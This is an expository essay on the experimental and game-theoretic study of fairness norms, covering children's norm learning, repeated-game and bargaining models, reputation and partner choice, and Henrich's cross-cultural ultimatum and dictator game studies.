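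Eight societies is a small sample, and adults may call an option correct because they chose it. The children provide stronger evidence, because the researchers varied the norm each child heard. *How to become good* describes how more than 800 children aged 4 to 17 watched one of three videos, each presenting a different norm, and then made the same choice as the adults. The videos had little effect on the youngest children, even though they had passed tests showing that they understood the videos. By about 6 to 8, children who saw the generous video were more likely to choose the generous option. This responsiveness developed similarly in all eight societies. Children's generosity began to differ between societies only at around 8 to 10.

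House and colleagues take this to mean that children everywhere develop the same readiness to follow norms and then use it to learn different ones. An earlier study by House's team also supports this view. According to the British Psychological Society's report on it, American children and children of the Aka, a foraging people in Central Africa, became more generous as they grew older, but Fijian children became more selfish into early adolescence. In each society, older children's choices tended to resemble those of the adults around them. The differences appeared only when children had to give something up to be generous. If all children simply came to dislike inequality as they grew up, the Fijian children shouldn't have become more selfish.

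House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2020), in *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment*, studied whether 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies would punish selfishness towards somebody else. Children began to enforce norms in this way in middle childhood, and the pattern was similar across the societies.

The youngest children understood the message in the videos but mostly ignored it. This is hard to explain if the children who followed the videos were only obeying an adult and had not adopted a norm, though that explanation remains possible.

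## The view that fairness is long-run self-interest

Even if children learn the local rule for sharing, that doesn't explain why the rule survives when people might gain by breaking it. Ken Binmore argues that they mostly can't gain, because villagers deal with the same neighbours for years and someone who cheats today ends up worse off later. A sensible selfish person would therefore share fairly.

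People can act fairly without calculating their long-run interest. The philosopher Brian Skyrms and the economist Peyton Young built models in which players who only copy whoever does well, or react to recent deals, often end up dividing things equally. Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber go further and argue that people have a sincere sense of fairness, which evolved because others preferred fair partners.

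### When cooperation pays

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get 2 each. If only one player defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who plays once and cares only about money will defect.

Now suppose that after every round there is a chance δ that the same two people play again. Both use permanent retaliation: they cooperate until the other defects, and from then on they always defect. A player who keeps cooperating can expect

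3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

A player who defects at once gets 5, then 2 in every later round:

5 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 5 + 2δ/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both payoffs by (1 − δ) gives 3 for cooperation and 5 − 3δ for defection, so cooperation is at least as good when δ is at least 2/3.

| Chance of another round | Keep cooperating | Defect at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 6 | 7 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 9 |
| 3/4 | 12 | 11 |
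| 9/10 | 30 | 23 |

Defecting gains a player 2 points now but loses 1 point in every later round, so it is worthwhile only if the relationship is likely to end soon. The players don't have to like each other to cooperate, but each has to see what the other did and start out expecting cooperation. If both expect defection, each does best by defecting, however long they go on meeting.

Experienced players of a 100-round game usually cooperate until near the end, as Binmore points out in *Economic Man—or Straw Man?*, his commentary on the fifteen-society study. In theory, players who know which round is the last have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the start. But cooperating until near the end can be the best way to make money if even a tiny fraction of players simply answer cooperation with cooperation.

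### Many stable divisions, and how a society settles on one

The threat of permanent retaliation can also sustain lopsided deals. Suppose Ana is expected to cooperate in every round, while Ben cooperates in three rounds out of four and defects in the fourth. Ana averages 2.25 a round and Ben averages 3.5. Both get more than the 2 they would get if cooperation broke down, so if they are likely enough to keep meeting, neither gains by breaking the deal. Ana is exploited if she thinks it would be fair for both to always cooperate and get 3 each. Some extortion strategies are designed to push a partner into deals like hers.

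According to the folk theorem in game theory, people can keep up on their own any deal they might sign if an outside authority enforced it, provided they have no secrets from each other and care enough about the future. From self-interest alone, we can therefore predict that a village will have some stable way of sharing, but not which one.

Binmore thinks that societies use norms of fairness to settle on one of the many stable arrangements, much as they use custom to settle which side of the road to drive on. The French drive on the right and the English on the left by custom rather than preference. Likewise, two societies can share differently even if their members are equally selfish.

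So far Binmore mostly agrees with the anthropologists. They disagree about rules that no longer benefit the people who follow them. The Aché shared meat freely as foragers but have had to take up farming. Binmore expects them to share in the old way at first, until free riders undermine the custom and a stronger sense of private property replaces it. He had no data showing that this had happened, but the prediction has the merit of being testable.

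The folk theorem doesn't explain why so many people settle on half. Skyrms studied this with a game in which two players each demand a third, a half or two thirds of a cake. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, and otherwise they get nothing. He let successful demands spread through a simulated population, and from about 62% of random starting points everyone ended up demanding half.

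The other populations got stuck in an unequal mixture, with half the players demanding two thirds and half demanding one third. The modest players always get their third. The greedy ones get two thirds when they meet a modest player, which happens half the time, so they also average a third. A newcomer who demands half succeeds only against modest players and averages a quarter. The mixture is therefore stable, although everyone would do better if they all demanded half. Skyrms found that equal division wins more often when players are somewhat more likely to meet their own type, because greedy players then meet each other more often and get nothing.

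### Young's model of bargaining

In Young's 1993 model, people from two groups, such as landlords and tenants, repeatedly bargain over how to divide something. Each side names its demand, as in Skyrms's game. A player first looks at a sample of the other side's recent demands, then chooses the demand that would have earned the most against them. Now and then someone makes a mistake or tries something odd. A custom lasts until enough of these odd demands happen to fall within one person's sample.

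Suppose a landlord and a tenant divide 10 units, the custom is 5 each, and everyone looks at 20 past deals. A tenant who finds that k of the 20 landlords asked for 6 can still ask for 5 and expect 5 × (1 − k/20), or give in and take 4 for certain. The two choices are equally good when k is 4. If the custom is 8 for landlords and 2 for tenants, a landlord does better by accepting 7 once 3 of the 20 tenants have asked for 3. A tenant would need to see 10 landlords ask for 9 before accepting 1 was as good as asking for 2. The side with the larger share gives in sooner because one unit is a smaller fraction of what it gets. An equal split is therefore the hardest custom to dislodge when both sides are equally well informed.

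If tenants see only 10 deals, 2 odd demands are enough to move them away from an equal split. When shares are divided in small units and players don't mind risk, the longest-lasting custom gives each side a share proportional to the number of deals it sees, so these tenants would end up with about a third.

Edoardo Gallo tested part of this in an experiment that Young (2015) describes in *The Evolution of Social Norms*. Six buyers at a time bargained with a computerised seller over 17 units for 50 rounds. In 11 of 13 trials, at least five of the six buyers settled on the same demand. Buyers demanded less when most of them received little information, and buyers in a better connected network asked for about 10% more. These differences are in the predicted direction, but the shares are far from the predicted size. Under the proportional rule, poorly connected buyers would eventually get about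 a fifth, but buyers in every settled group got more than half. Fifty rounds may be too few to reach the predicted outcome. The buyers also knew that the seller was a program that adapted to past demands, which may have made them bolder.

Illinois farms where landlords and tenants split the harvest provide better evidence that bargaining customs are local. Young and Mary Burke found that over 98% of the share contracts they examined used one of three divisions: half each, two fifths and three fifths, or one third and two thirds. The custom in the north was half each, while landlords in the south got a third or two fifths. The best farms in one northern county were almost twice as productive as the worst, but nearly all used the same split. If each landlord and tenant had bargained purely on the value of the land, there should have been many more kinds of contract.

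Young expects customs to be uniform within a community, to differ between communities that have little contact, and to last a long time before changing suddenly. That fits many of the differences between the fifteen societies, but it doesn't easily explain why the Achuar and Quichua, who often intermarry, make very different offers. The Machiguenga's usual offer of 15% is also hard to explain. People who take either role at random should have the same information, which favours an equal split in the long run, so under this model such a low offer could only be an accident that hasn't been corrected yet.

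These predictions also depend on why people depart from the custom. *Evolutionary Bargaining with Intentional Idiosyncratic Play* (Naidu, Hwang and Bowles, 2009) shows that a different division may last longest when people experiment only with demands that would benefit them if enough others followed.

### When accepting a low offer gives a person a bad name

A responder who accepts 10% of the money from a stranger gains that 10%, but may get lower offers later if other proposers hear about it. *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) models this possibility. Each simulated player offers a share p as proposer and accepts no less than a share q as responder. Players who earn more have more offspring or imitators, who copy their p and q with small errors.

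Without gossip, offers and demands both fall almost to zero. In a population where everyone offers and demands 40%, a player who offers 40% but would accept 10% does as well as the others, since nobody offers 10%. Such players can therefore become common by chance. Once they are common, proposers who make low offers do well and take over.

Nowak and colleagues then let proposers sometimes learn what a responder has accepted before, so soft responders receive lower offers. If those offers fall by an average of 10 percentage points, soft responders earn less than fair players and no longer spread among them by chance. In a population divided between fair players and players who offer and accept 10%, the 10% players now win only if they start as more than 70% of the population. In simulations with 100 players, offers rose towards half as more people heard about each accepted deal, or as each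 player took part in more deals, without requiring any two players to meet twice.

Sigmund, Hauert and Nowak (2001), in *Reward and punishment*, also found that in small public goods games, neither punishment nor reward led players who learned or imitated to cooperate unless reputation was involved.

However, equality is partly built into the ultimatum model. Nowak and colleagues excluded players who demand more as responders than they would keep for themselves as proposers. Without that restriction, perfect information would let responders hold out for offers approaching 100%. Reputation alone therefore explains why responders get more than a tiny share, but offers don't go past half because of the limit on what responders may demand.

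The model implies that people should divide things more equally where they deal with each other often and news travels fast. The Machiguenga, who seldom cooperate outside the family, fit this well. City students fit less well, because they offered far more than the Machiguenga even though a student can be stingy with a stranger and expect nobody to hear about it.

*Fair Topologies* (Mosleh and Heydari, 2017) reports another simulation, in which players bargained with their neighbours in 26 networks and copied neighbours who did better. Offers were lower where each player had many partners, and higher where the network was divided into distinct communities, because fair players could cluster together and benefit from each other. So a village where everyone deals with everyone should be less fair on this model, but fairer on Nowak's, since word gets around. To decide between the two models,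 researchers would have to measure who deals with whom in real societies, and who hears about it.

### How choosing partners leads to shares in proportion to work

Baumard, André and Sperber think people avoid bad deals mainly by finding someone better to work with. Suppose people work in pairs, each unit of work produces 10 baskets of food, and strong workers do two units while weak workers do one. Two strong workers produce 40 baskets and get 20 each, and two weak workers produce 20 and get 10 each.

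If a strong worker joins a weak one, they produce 30. The strong worker won't take less than 20, the amount another strong partner would offer, and the weak worker won't take less than 10. They stay together only if they split the 30 into 20 and 10, the same ratio as their work. Neither needs to threaten or punish the other, because each can leave.

The argument depends on how easily people can change partners. If each worker would lose 4 baskets by finding a new partner, the strong worker will stay for as few as 16 of the 30 and the weak worker for as few as 6, so any split that gives the strong worker 16 to 24 is stable. If each would lose 5 or more, an equal split is stable too. Proportional shares should therefore be most common where people can easily change partners and can see how much others contribute. Security of property may matter too. In a model in *Egalitarianism* (Bagnoli and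 Negroni, 2019), two parties invest before they bargain, and equal division is more likely to emerge when they can't be sure of keeping what their own investment produces.

Partner choice also favors sincere fairness, because someone who is fair only when watched will sometimes misjudge whether anyone is watching and lose partners. Baumard and colleagues think that being fair out of habit or conviction was a safer way to keep a good reputation, which would explain why people still share when nobody can find out. They attribute differences between societies partly to how players understood the game, for example whether they saw the money as the proposer's own or as earned by the pair together.

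The findings of a recent field study, *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), are hard to reconcile with this view. The study was done among the Derung, who farm in the mountains of Yunnan, China. Households there often farm a plot together and by custom divide the harvest equally, even if one household sends more workers. Land and labour have recently become more valuable, so households that contribute more now lose more by following the custom. In an ultimatum game about dividing 50 jin (25 kg) of rice, the researchers told some proposers that their household had sent two workers and the other household had sent one. Of these proposers, 57% still offered half, although 15 of the 21 who did so thought that dividing by labour was best.

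Misjudging their neighbours doesn't fully explain this, since 51 of the 72 people surveyed afterwards correctly guessed that most villagers preferred to divide by labour in this case. People who had contributed more in real partnerships rarely expected anyone to disapprove if they asked for a larger share. Yan and colleagues conclude that the Derung follow the custom because it is the custom, which is the reason many Derung gave, and not because they would be worse off if they broke it.

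The game on its own is weaker evidence than the interviews. A proposer who offers a third keeps about 33 jin if the responder accepts, while one who offers half safely keeps 25. Even a selfish proposer should therefore offer half unless they are at least 75% sure that a third would be accepted, and people who guess their neighbours' opinions from their own may not be that sure. Young would also expect an old custom to outlast the conditions that favoured it. But if people keep dividing equally when they see a better deal and expect no trouble for asking for it, self-interest isn't maintaining the custom, at least for now.

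### Do players carry habits from daily life into the laboratory?

Binmore has to explain why people share in one-off games, where none of these benefits exist. He thinks newcomers to a strange game do what they would do in the real situation it resembles. He points to the Orma's "harambee game", in which nobody punished free riders, although villagers do punish people who don't pay into a real harambee. On this view, it would be a mistake to invent a taste for generosity to explain the Orma's contributions, because contributing made sense in their everyday lives.

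*Economic models are not evolutionary models* (2005), another commentary on the fifteen-society study, raises the simpler possibility that people in such small, close groups didn't believe they were anonymous. They would then have had a real reputation to protect. This might explain some of the generosity, but the Machiguenga also live in small groups and gave little.

If habits explain sharing in one-off games, players should drop those habits as they learn that sharing loses them money. Binmore says this happens in public goods games, where about 90% of players free ride after playing repeatedly with new partners each time. That figure may be somewhat high, since 73% contributed nothing in the final round of the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected. Binmore complains that Henrich and colleagues dismiss worries about inexperience, and he guesses that people in the fifteen societies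 never played the same game twice. Henrich and colleagues say that players often don't change their behaviour when an experiment is repeated, but they also report that contributions to a common fund fall towards zero.

Contributions can fall even if people aren't selfish, since those who contribute only if others do will stop when others stop. The economist James Andreoni once surprised players after ten rounds by telling them they would start again, and contributions jumped back up. Players who had merely learned that free riding pays should have kept free riding.

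The ultimatum game is harder for Binmore to explain, because players' behavior changes little with practice. He replies that learning in this game should be extremely slow. In one of his simulations, proposers began by offering about $33 out of $40 and eventually offered about $10, but offers took some 60,000 periods to move noticeably. If nearly everyone offers the expected amount, a responder who would refuse a lower offer rarely loses anything, so there is little to learn from. That explains why offers might not change over ten rounds, but it doesn't explain well why a student who has been offered 20%, and can see what refusing costs, still refuses. Binmore's reply also makes the theory very hard to refute, since no experiment can run for 60,000 rounds.

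### Is some cooperation just confusion?

Some players may contribute because they don't understand that keeping their money pays better. Andreoni tested this in 1995 by paying some players according to how they ranked within their group, so that contributing could no longer make the group richer. He estimated that about 75% of players in the ordinary game cooperated, and that around half of them were confused about the incentives. Daniel Houser and Robert Kurzban had people knowingly play in groups where all the other members were computers. These players contributed about 54% as much as people in all-human groups, even though no one else could benefit.

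In a 2013 study, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and Stuart West told some players only that they could put coins into a "black box" that would return some amount, without mentioning other people. These players contributed about as much as players in the standard game. When the experimenters stressed how contributions benefited others, people contributed less, the opposite of what one would expect if they contributed out of kindness. When the experimenters changed the payoffs so that players earned the most by contributing everything, many still held some back.

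In 2016, Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had 72 people play with computers and say how much they would contribute for each amount the computers contributed. About half gave more when the computers gave more, and about a fifth gave nothing. Researchers had found a similar division among people playing with other people. They had called those who gave more when others did "conditional cooperators", assuming they cared about fairness, but nobody can be fair to a program that gets no money. Players who misunderstood how to earn the most also tended to contribute more, and the usual test questions before the game didn't identify all of them.

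These experiments seriously weaken the case for inferring people's preferences directly from their contributions, but they don't show that all cooperation is a mistake. In both Andreoni's and Houser and Kurzban's estimates, confusion explains only about half of it. The black-box players may have contributed a middling amount because they had no idea what to do, while players in the standard game contributed a similar amount for other reasons. And someone who matches a computer's contributions may be following a rule that works well with people, such as "do your part if others do theirs", without considering whether it applies to a computer. That would support Binmore's account of habits, or the norm view, more than plain confusion.

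Confusion is also a poor explanation for refusals in the ultimatum game. A responder offered $3 only needs to see that $3 is more than nothing. They don't have to multiply anything or guess what three other people will do.

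## How much societies differ in the same game, and what predicts the difference

Even students, whose results are the benchmark for these games, play the ultimatum game somewhat differently from one country to another. Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues ran it in four cities for *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (1991). They also ran the market game described earlier, which ended the same way in every city. In the ultimatum game, students in all four cities departed from what self-interest predicts, but by different amounts. According to first-round figures that Henrich later compiled, the average offer was 45% in Pittsburgh and Tokyo and 36% in Jerusalem. The most common offer in all three cities was half.

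Running both the bargaining game and the market game gave the researchers a limited check on their methods. If a poor translation or an experimenter's manner had caused the differences in bargaining, it might have disturbed the market as well. But Fehr and Schmidt showed that competition leads to the same result whatever the players are like, so a poor translation could have changed people's idea of a fair offer without visibly affecting the market.

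In *Ultimatum bargaining behavior in Israel, Japan, Slovenia, and the United States*, Costa-Gomes and Zauner later fitted a model of social preferences to the same results. In their model, players care about their own money, the other player's money and how uncertain the payoff is. They found that, on average, responders in all four countries disliked the proposer earning money. If a responder counts each dollar the proposer gets as a loss of 25 cents, an offer of $2 out of $10 is worth 2 − 0.25 × 8 = 0, and the responder refuses anything lower. If the loss is 50 cents, the limit rises to $3.33. The finding fits the view that people share a motive that varies in strength, but it doesn't explain why the strength varies.

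### Fifteen small-scale societies

The Machiguenga experiment of 1996 was the first sign of much larger differences, but nobody knew whether its low offers reflected Machiguenga life or something odd about the experiment. In 1997, twelve field researchers and several economists met and redesigned the games for people who couldn't read. The field researchers then ran them among foragers, herders and small farmers in 12 countries. Henrich and colleagues report on 564 pairs who played the ultimatum game once, anonymously, for at least a day's wage.

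The table shows five of the fifteen societies, with the Pittsburgh students for comparison.

| Group | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer | Offers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20 (made-up offers) |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |
| Pittsburgh students | 27 | 45% | 50% | 6 of 27 |
| Tsimane, Bolivia | 70 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | 55 | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
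| Machiguenga, Peru | 21 | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |

The Quichua of Ecuador had the lowest average, 25%. The gap between them and Lamalera is more than three times the gap between Jerusalem and the other two student cities.

Responders differed just as much. Nearly half of the offers to the Tsimane were 30% or less, and they accepted all of them. The Quichua accepted every offer too, although more than half were that low. The Hadza refused 9 of the 21 offers of 20% or less. In about half of the societies, responders behaved roughly as the selfishness axiom predicts, unlike American students. In some of these societies, this is weak evidence that people would accept low offers, because they received so few. The Aché also accepted everything, but only two of their 51 offers were 20% or less.

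No society fits the axiom as a whole, because proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any of them, even where responders would probably have accepted it.

Average contributions to a common fund were fairly similar among University of Michigan students (43%) and the Tsimane (54%), but the students were much more likely to contribute nothing or everything. Among the students, 33% contributed nothing and 26% contributed everything, compared with 5% and 1.5% of the Tsimane. Societies that offered more in the ultimatum game also tended to contribute more to the fund, with a correlation of 0.79, but only six societies played both games.

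Some of the samples are very small, with only ten pairs each among the Torguud and the Kazakhs. Sangu farmers in Tanzania refused 5 of 20 offers and Sangu herders refused 1 of 20, but a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 18% of the time if both groups were equally ready to refuse. The overall spread is more reliable. The average sample had 38 pairs, compared with 29 in the four-city study, and Henrich and colleagues found no sign that the small samples were furthest from the overall average.

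The field researchers also ran the games in different ways. Some told players the money belonged to the pair, and others said it belonged to the proposer. In Lamalera, the anthropologist Michael Alvard used packs of cigarettes so that the game wouldn't look like gambling. In Ecuador, John Patton invited people to a *minga*, the local word for a cooperative work party. Some researchers paid a fee for turning up, and some went from house to house instead of gathering people in one place.

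Differences in procedure probably didn't cause the main result. Henrich used the same instructions with the Mapuche, the Machiguenga and students in Los Angeles. The Mapuche offered 34% on average, and the averages of the other two groups were 22 points apart. Among students, most changes of procedure shift offers by much less than that. Describing the game as a seller naming a price changes offers by about 10% of the sum, and multiplying the stakes by up to 25 changes them by only 1% or 2%. Making the winner of a quiz the proposer has a larger effect, but none of the field researchers did anything like that.

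Knowing the experimenter could also make people more generous, and these anthropologists had often lived with the players for years. Henrich tried to control for this in Los Angeles by recruiting students from an anthropology department where people knew him. The department had about 70 adults, like the Machiguenga village, and he told players in both places that their partner came from their own community. The students still offered nearly twice as much as the Machiguenga. Across the other sites, how long a researcher had spent in the field didn't predict offers either.

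It is hard to be sure that everyone understood the game. Henrich turned away several Machiguenga who couldn't answer the test questions after more than half an hour of explanation. Among the Mapuche, people who understood the game better didn't play differently from the rest. Among the Hadza, women who learned the game more quickly made higher offers, but men who learned it more quickly didn't. The difference among women may be because the quicker learners came from larger camps, where women offered more.

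### Do proposers offer more than they need to?

As with students, proposers may make generous offers only because they fear refusal. To test this, researchers can estimate the income-maximising offer, the one that would earn a proposer the most given how often people in that society refuse. If everyone accepts 40%, for example, a proposer who offers half gives away a tenth of the sum for no financial return.

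Henrich and colleagues compared this estimate of the income-maximising offer with the average offer in each society that had suitable data, resampling each society's data a thousand times as they did for the Pittsburgh students. The average offer was above the income-maximising one in essentially every resample among the Achuar, the Shona, the Orma and the Sangu herders, and in more than 98% of resamples among the Machiguenga and the Mapuche. The exceptions were the Hadza and the Sangu farmers, whose average offers were about equal to the income-maximising one.

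Henrich and colleagues couldn't make the estimate for the Aché, Tsimane, Kazakhs or Quichua because nobody in those groups refused an offer. They also couldn't make it for the Au and Gnau, who didn't become more willing to accept as offers rose.

These estimates of the income-maximising offer are shaky because they depend on very few refusals. Orma responders refused two of 56 offers, and Machiguenga responders refused one of 21. One more refusal at a different offer size could have changed an estimate considerably. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge this, and their resampling shows much more uncertainty in the income-maximising offers than in the average offers.

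Risk aversion might explain the gap. Suppose a proposer believes that people always accept an offer of 40% and accept an offer of 10% two times out of three. Both offers earn the proposer 60% on average, but the first is certain, so someone who dislikes risk prefers it. To test this, Henrich and colleagues assumed that a sum of money x is worth x^r to a player, where an r below 1 means the player dislikes risk. For each society, they calculated the r that would make its average offer the best choice.

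The levels of risk aversion needed to explain the offers were mostly implausibly high. Apart from the Hadza and Sangu farmers, whose offers needed no explanation, the Shona of Zimbabwe were the least extreme case. A Shona proposer would have to value a 50% chance of $9 at no more than 4 cents, which implies an r of about 0.13. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated an r of 0.81 from laboratory choices, which would value the same gamble at about $3.80. When researchers offered real gambles to the Mapuche and Sangu, both groups tended to prefer risk, and the strength of that preference didn't predict their offers.

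Pessimism about refusals fits the actual offers better. Proposers don't know how often others will refuse, so a cautious one might assume the worst. Henrich and colleagues used the thousand resamples to calculate a range of income-maximising offers, then compared the highest with what people offered.

| Society | Average offer | Most pessimistic income-maximising offer |
|---|---|---|
| Shona | 44% | 40% |
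| Orma | 43% | 40% |
| Achuar | 42% | 30% |
| Sangu herders | 41% | 33% |
| Mapuche | 33.5% | 33% |
| Machiguenga | 26% | 25% |

Players seem to have guessed the highest offer that anyone might refuse, and then offered slightly more. Some of the Los Angeles students told Henrich they thought most people would accept less than half, but they wanted to be sure of getting their $80. This explanation fits the Mapuche and Machiguenga very well, but it fits the Achuar less well because they offered 12 points more than even the most pessimistic estimate.

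Pessimism about rejection, unlike risk aversion, remains a possible explanation for the offers, so in several societies the ultimatum offers alone can't prove that proposers cared about fairness. A pessimistic proposer may want only money, but must still believe that some responders will give up money to punish a low offer. That belief departs from the selfishness axiom. Proposers may also dread a refusal because it can feel like an insult or start a quarrel.

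Pessimism about rejection can't explain why people give in dictator games, where nobody can refuse. Orma dictators gave 31% of the stake on average and Tsimane dictators gave 32%, which is 70% and 86% of the average ultimatum game offers in those societies. Few dictators in either society gave nothing, which is more common among students.

### Market integration and payoffs to cooperation

To explain why people in some societies offered more than people in others, the team ranked the societies on several features of daily life. The researchers lined up, and each compared the society they had studied with those studied by the people on either side. They swapped places until nobody needed to move.

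Two measures best predicted the differences between societies. The first, payoffs to cooperation, is how much people's livelihoods depend on working with others outside the immediate family. The Machiguenga and Tsimane, whose families provide for themselves, ranked near the bottom on this measure, and the whalers of Lamalera ranked at the top. The second, market integration, is how much a community relies on buying and selling. The Hadza ranked low because their lives would change little if markets disappeared, and the Orma ranked higher because they often trade livestock and work for wages.

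Societies with more trade also had larger settlements and more complex politics. Henrich and colleagues couldn't separate these effects, so they averaged the three rankings into one market index. Payoffs to cooperation had almost no correlation with it. Their equation for a society's average offer, as a percentage of the sum, is

average offer = 26.1 + 2.1 × (payoffs to cooperation) + 1.2 × (market index)

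The next table applies it to the same five societies. The predictions are arithmetic from the published figures.

| Society | Payoffs to cooperation | Market index | Predicted offer | Actual offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera | 7 | 9 | 52% | 57% |
| Aché | 6 | 5 | 45% | 48% |
| Hadza | 4 | 1.25 | 36% | 33% |
| Machiguenga | 1 | 4.5 | 34% | 26% |
| Tsimane | 1 | 2.75 | 32% | 37% |

The cooperation and market measures together account for 47% of the variation between societies' average offers. If one society ranks a standard deviation above another on either measure, its average offer tends to be about half a standard deviation higher. Predictions based on the two measures get the broad order right, but some are far off. The Machiguenga and Tsimane rank equally on cooperation and the Machiguenga rank higher on the market index, so the predicted offer is slightly higher for the Machiguenga.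 Their actual average offer was 11 percentage points lower than that of the Tsimane.

The researchers ranked the societies after returning from the field, when they already knew their own results, so a researcher who had seen generous offers might have remembered more cooperation. To check the ranking of political complexity, the team asked an outside expert on the subject, Allen Johnson, who hadn't seen the results. His ranking correlated 0.9 with Henrich's and predicted offers about equally well. The main results also held when the team swapped societies that were next to each other in the rankings. But no outside expert ranked the societies on payoffs to cooperation, the stronger predictor.

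Market integration and cooperation don't seem to raise offers by making refusals more likely. When Henrich and colleagues added the income-maximising offer to the equation, it had a small negative effect that could easily be due to chance, and the effects of market integration and cooperation stayed large. The test covered only nine groups, but it suggests that pessimism about refusals explains high offers within a society better than it explains differences in offers between societies.

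### Most of the variation is between individuals

A person's society explained only about 12% of the variation in individual offers, so the offers of two people from the same society typically differ about 94% as much as those of two people chosen from the whole sample. The two predictors explain about half of the variation between societies, and therefore only around 6% of the variation between people. Knowing that a proposer was Aché rather than Hadza would improve a guess about the offer, but the guess would still often be wrong.

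Some of the other 88% of the variation must be hesitation or guesswork rather than personality, because each person made a single decision in an unfamiliar game. Henrich and colleagues found that, across the whole sample, a proposer's sex, age, education and relative wealth didn't predict their offer after accounting for the proposer's society. There were scattered exceptions, such as among the Tsimane, where men offered 10% more than women and people with less schooling offered more than those with more.

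People who took part in markets more than their neighbours didn't generally offer more in the ultimatum game. Wage labour had no effect on offers in six societies, and the only clear exception was the Orma, whose wage labourers offered more. Machiguenga who grew more crops for sale may also have offered more, but the evidence was marginal. If buying and selling directly taught each person to be fair, the effect should have appeared more often. Trade could still make a whole community fairer, because people who rarely trade may learn how to treat strangers from neighbours who often do.

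Michael Gurven ran the games in five Tsimane villages at different distances by river from San Borja, the only market town in the area. The village someone came from predicted their behaviour better than anything else he measured, but people in villages nearer the town didn't offer more or contribute more to the common fund.

Villages of the same people can differ substantially. When a study uses only one or two communities to represent each people, part of the gap it finds between societies may only reflect which villages the researchers happened to visit. Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace raised this objection in 2011, after finding that villages of the Pahari Korwa, a people in central India, differed in cooperation about as much as separate societies do. They argued that population and local environment may explain differences that others had attributed to culture.

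Average offers in the largest Hadza camp and in the smaller ones are 13 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the study found between many whole societies. This makes "the Hadza offer 33%" less useful than it sounds. Culture may still matter, since neighbouring villages can have different norms.

### Purchased calories, religion and community size

The first study relied on subjective rankings, and its procedures differed from site to site. *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich and thirteen colleagues, 2010) reports a second study that dealt with many of these problems. The researchers tested 2,148 randomly chosen adults in 15 populations, ten of them new. They used the same instructions everywhere, had translators check them by translating them back, and always set the stakes at one day's local wage.

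The researchers also replaced the market ranking with a measure of the percentage of a household's calories that it bought instead of growing, hunting or fishing. The community average was zero for the Hadza, 7% for the Tsimane, 69% for the Samburu herders of Kenya, and 100% for a town in Missouri and for workers in Accra, the capital of Ghana.

People played the dictator game, the ultimatum game and a third game with a bystander. In the third game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say, and the bystander receives half as much as that sum. The bystander can then punish the divider by paying a fifth of this money to make the divider lose three times the payment. Someone who cared only about money would never do this. For example, if a player with $100 gives away $10, a bystander who punishes pays $10 out of $50. The divider ends up with $60 instead of $90, and the other player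 still has $10.

Communities that bought more of their food made higher offers in all three games. The researchers allowed for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size. The table shows how much the average offer rose, in percentage points of the sum.

| Game | Buying 20 points more of one's food | Belonging to Islam or Christianity |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 3.4 | 6.4 (uncertain) |
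| Ultimatum game | 2.0 | 10.4 |
| Game with a bystander | 2.2 | 0.5 (no clear effect) |

By this estimate, dictators in a community that buys as much of its food as the Samburu would give about 10 percentage points more than those in one that buys as little as the Tsimane. A dictator who followed a world religion and bought all their food would give about 23 points more than one who followed a local religion and bought none. That difference is slightly larger than the gap between the lowest and highest dictator averages in the study, 26% and 47%.

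The pattern is much clearer for communities than for individuals, as it was in the first study. Purchased food accounts for 52% of the variation between the 15 populations' average dictator gifts. Among individuals, all the predictors together explain only 10% to 14% of the variation in offers.

New Guinea is the main exception. The Au bought only 1% of their calories but made relatively high offers, as they had in the first study. The researchers added a second people from Papua New Guinea, the Sursurunga, to see whether the Au were unusual, and found the same thing. When they left the Au out, purchased food accounted for 71% of the variation in average gifts. Leaving out the case that fits worst will improve the fit, but the researchers had a reason to try it. They had picked the Sursurunga because the Au looked unusual, so the sample had too many exceptions of one kind.

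The result for religion is much weaker. In the study, 89% of participants were Muslim or Christian. The Hadza sample had no Muslims or Christians, and most of the other populations had few or no people outside those two religions, so it is hard to separate the effect of religion from everything else that is unusual about the Hadza and a few other groups. When the researchers compared populations only within continents, the effect of religion on offers disappeared. It generally returned when they looked at Africa alone, but Henrich and his co-authors call any conclusion about religion tentative.

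People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. In the ultimatum game, responders said which offers they would accept before they heard the real one, which revealed each person's minimum. Oosterbeek and colleagues had found that responders are pickier when they answer this way, so these results aren't directly comparable with refusals in the first study. In the researchers' model, as a community grows from 50 people to 5,000, the most common minimum rises from nothing to half. Bystanders also become stricter as communities grow.

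Henrich and his co-authors attribute this to how people enforce rules. In a village of 50, everyone soon hears who has been unfair and can stop helping that person. In a town of 5,000, gossip doesn't reach everyone, so more people have to be willing to punish unfairness themselves. The pattern fits poorly with Nowak and colleagues' model, in which gossip gives responders a reason to refuse low offers. If players carried that reason over from daily life, people in the smallest communities should have been the most willing to refuse low offers, but they were the least willing.

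Adding a bystander who could punish usually made people give less than they gave in the ordinary dictator game. This remains puzzling, because fear of punishment should have made them give more. Perhaps some people stop thinking about what is right once enforcing it becomes someone else's job, but the study wasn't designed to test that.

### Do markets make people fairer?

Henrich and his co-authors suggest that trade with strangers needs norms of fairness, because people who expect to be cheated won't trade. Societies with such norms could trade more and grow larger, and other societies might then copy them or be conquered by them. People who grow up in these societies would come to treat strangers fairly even when nobody could find out if they didn't.

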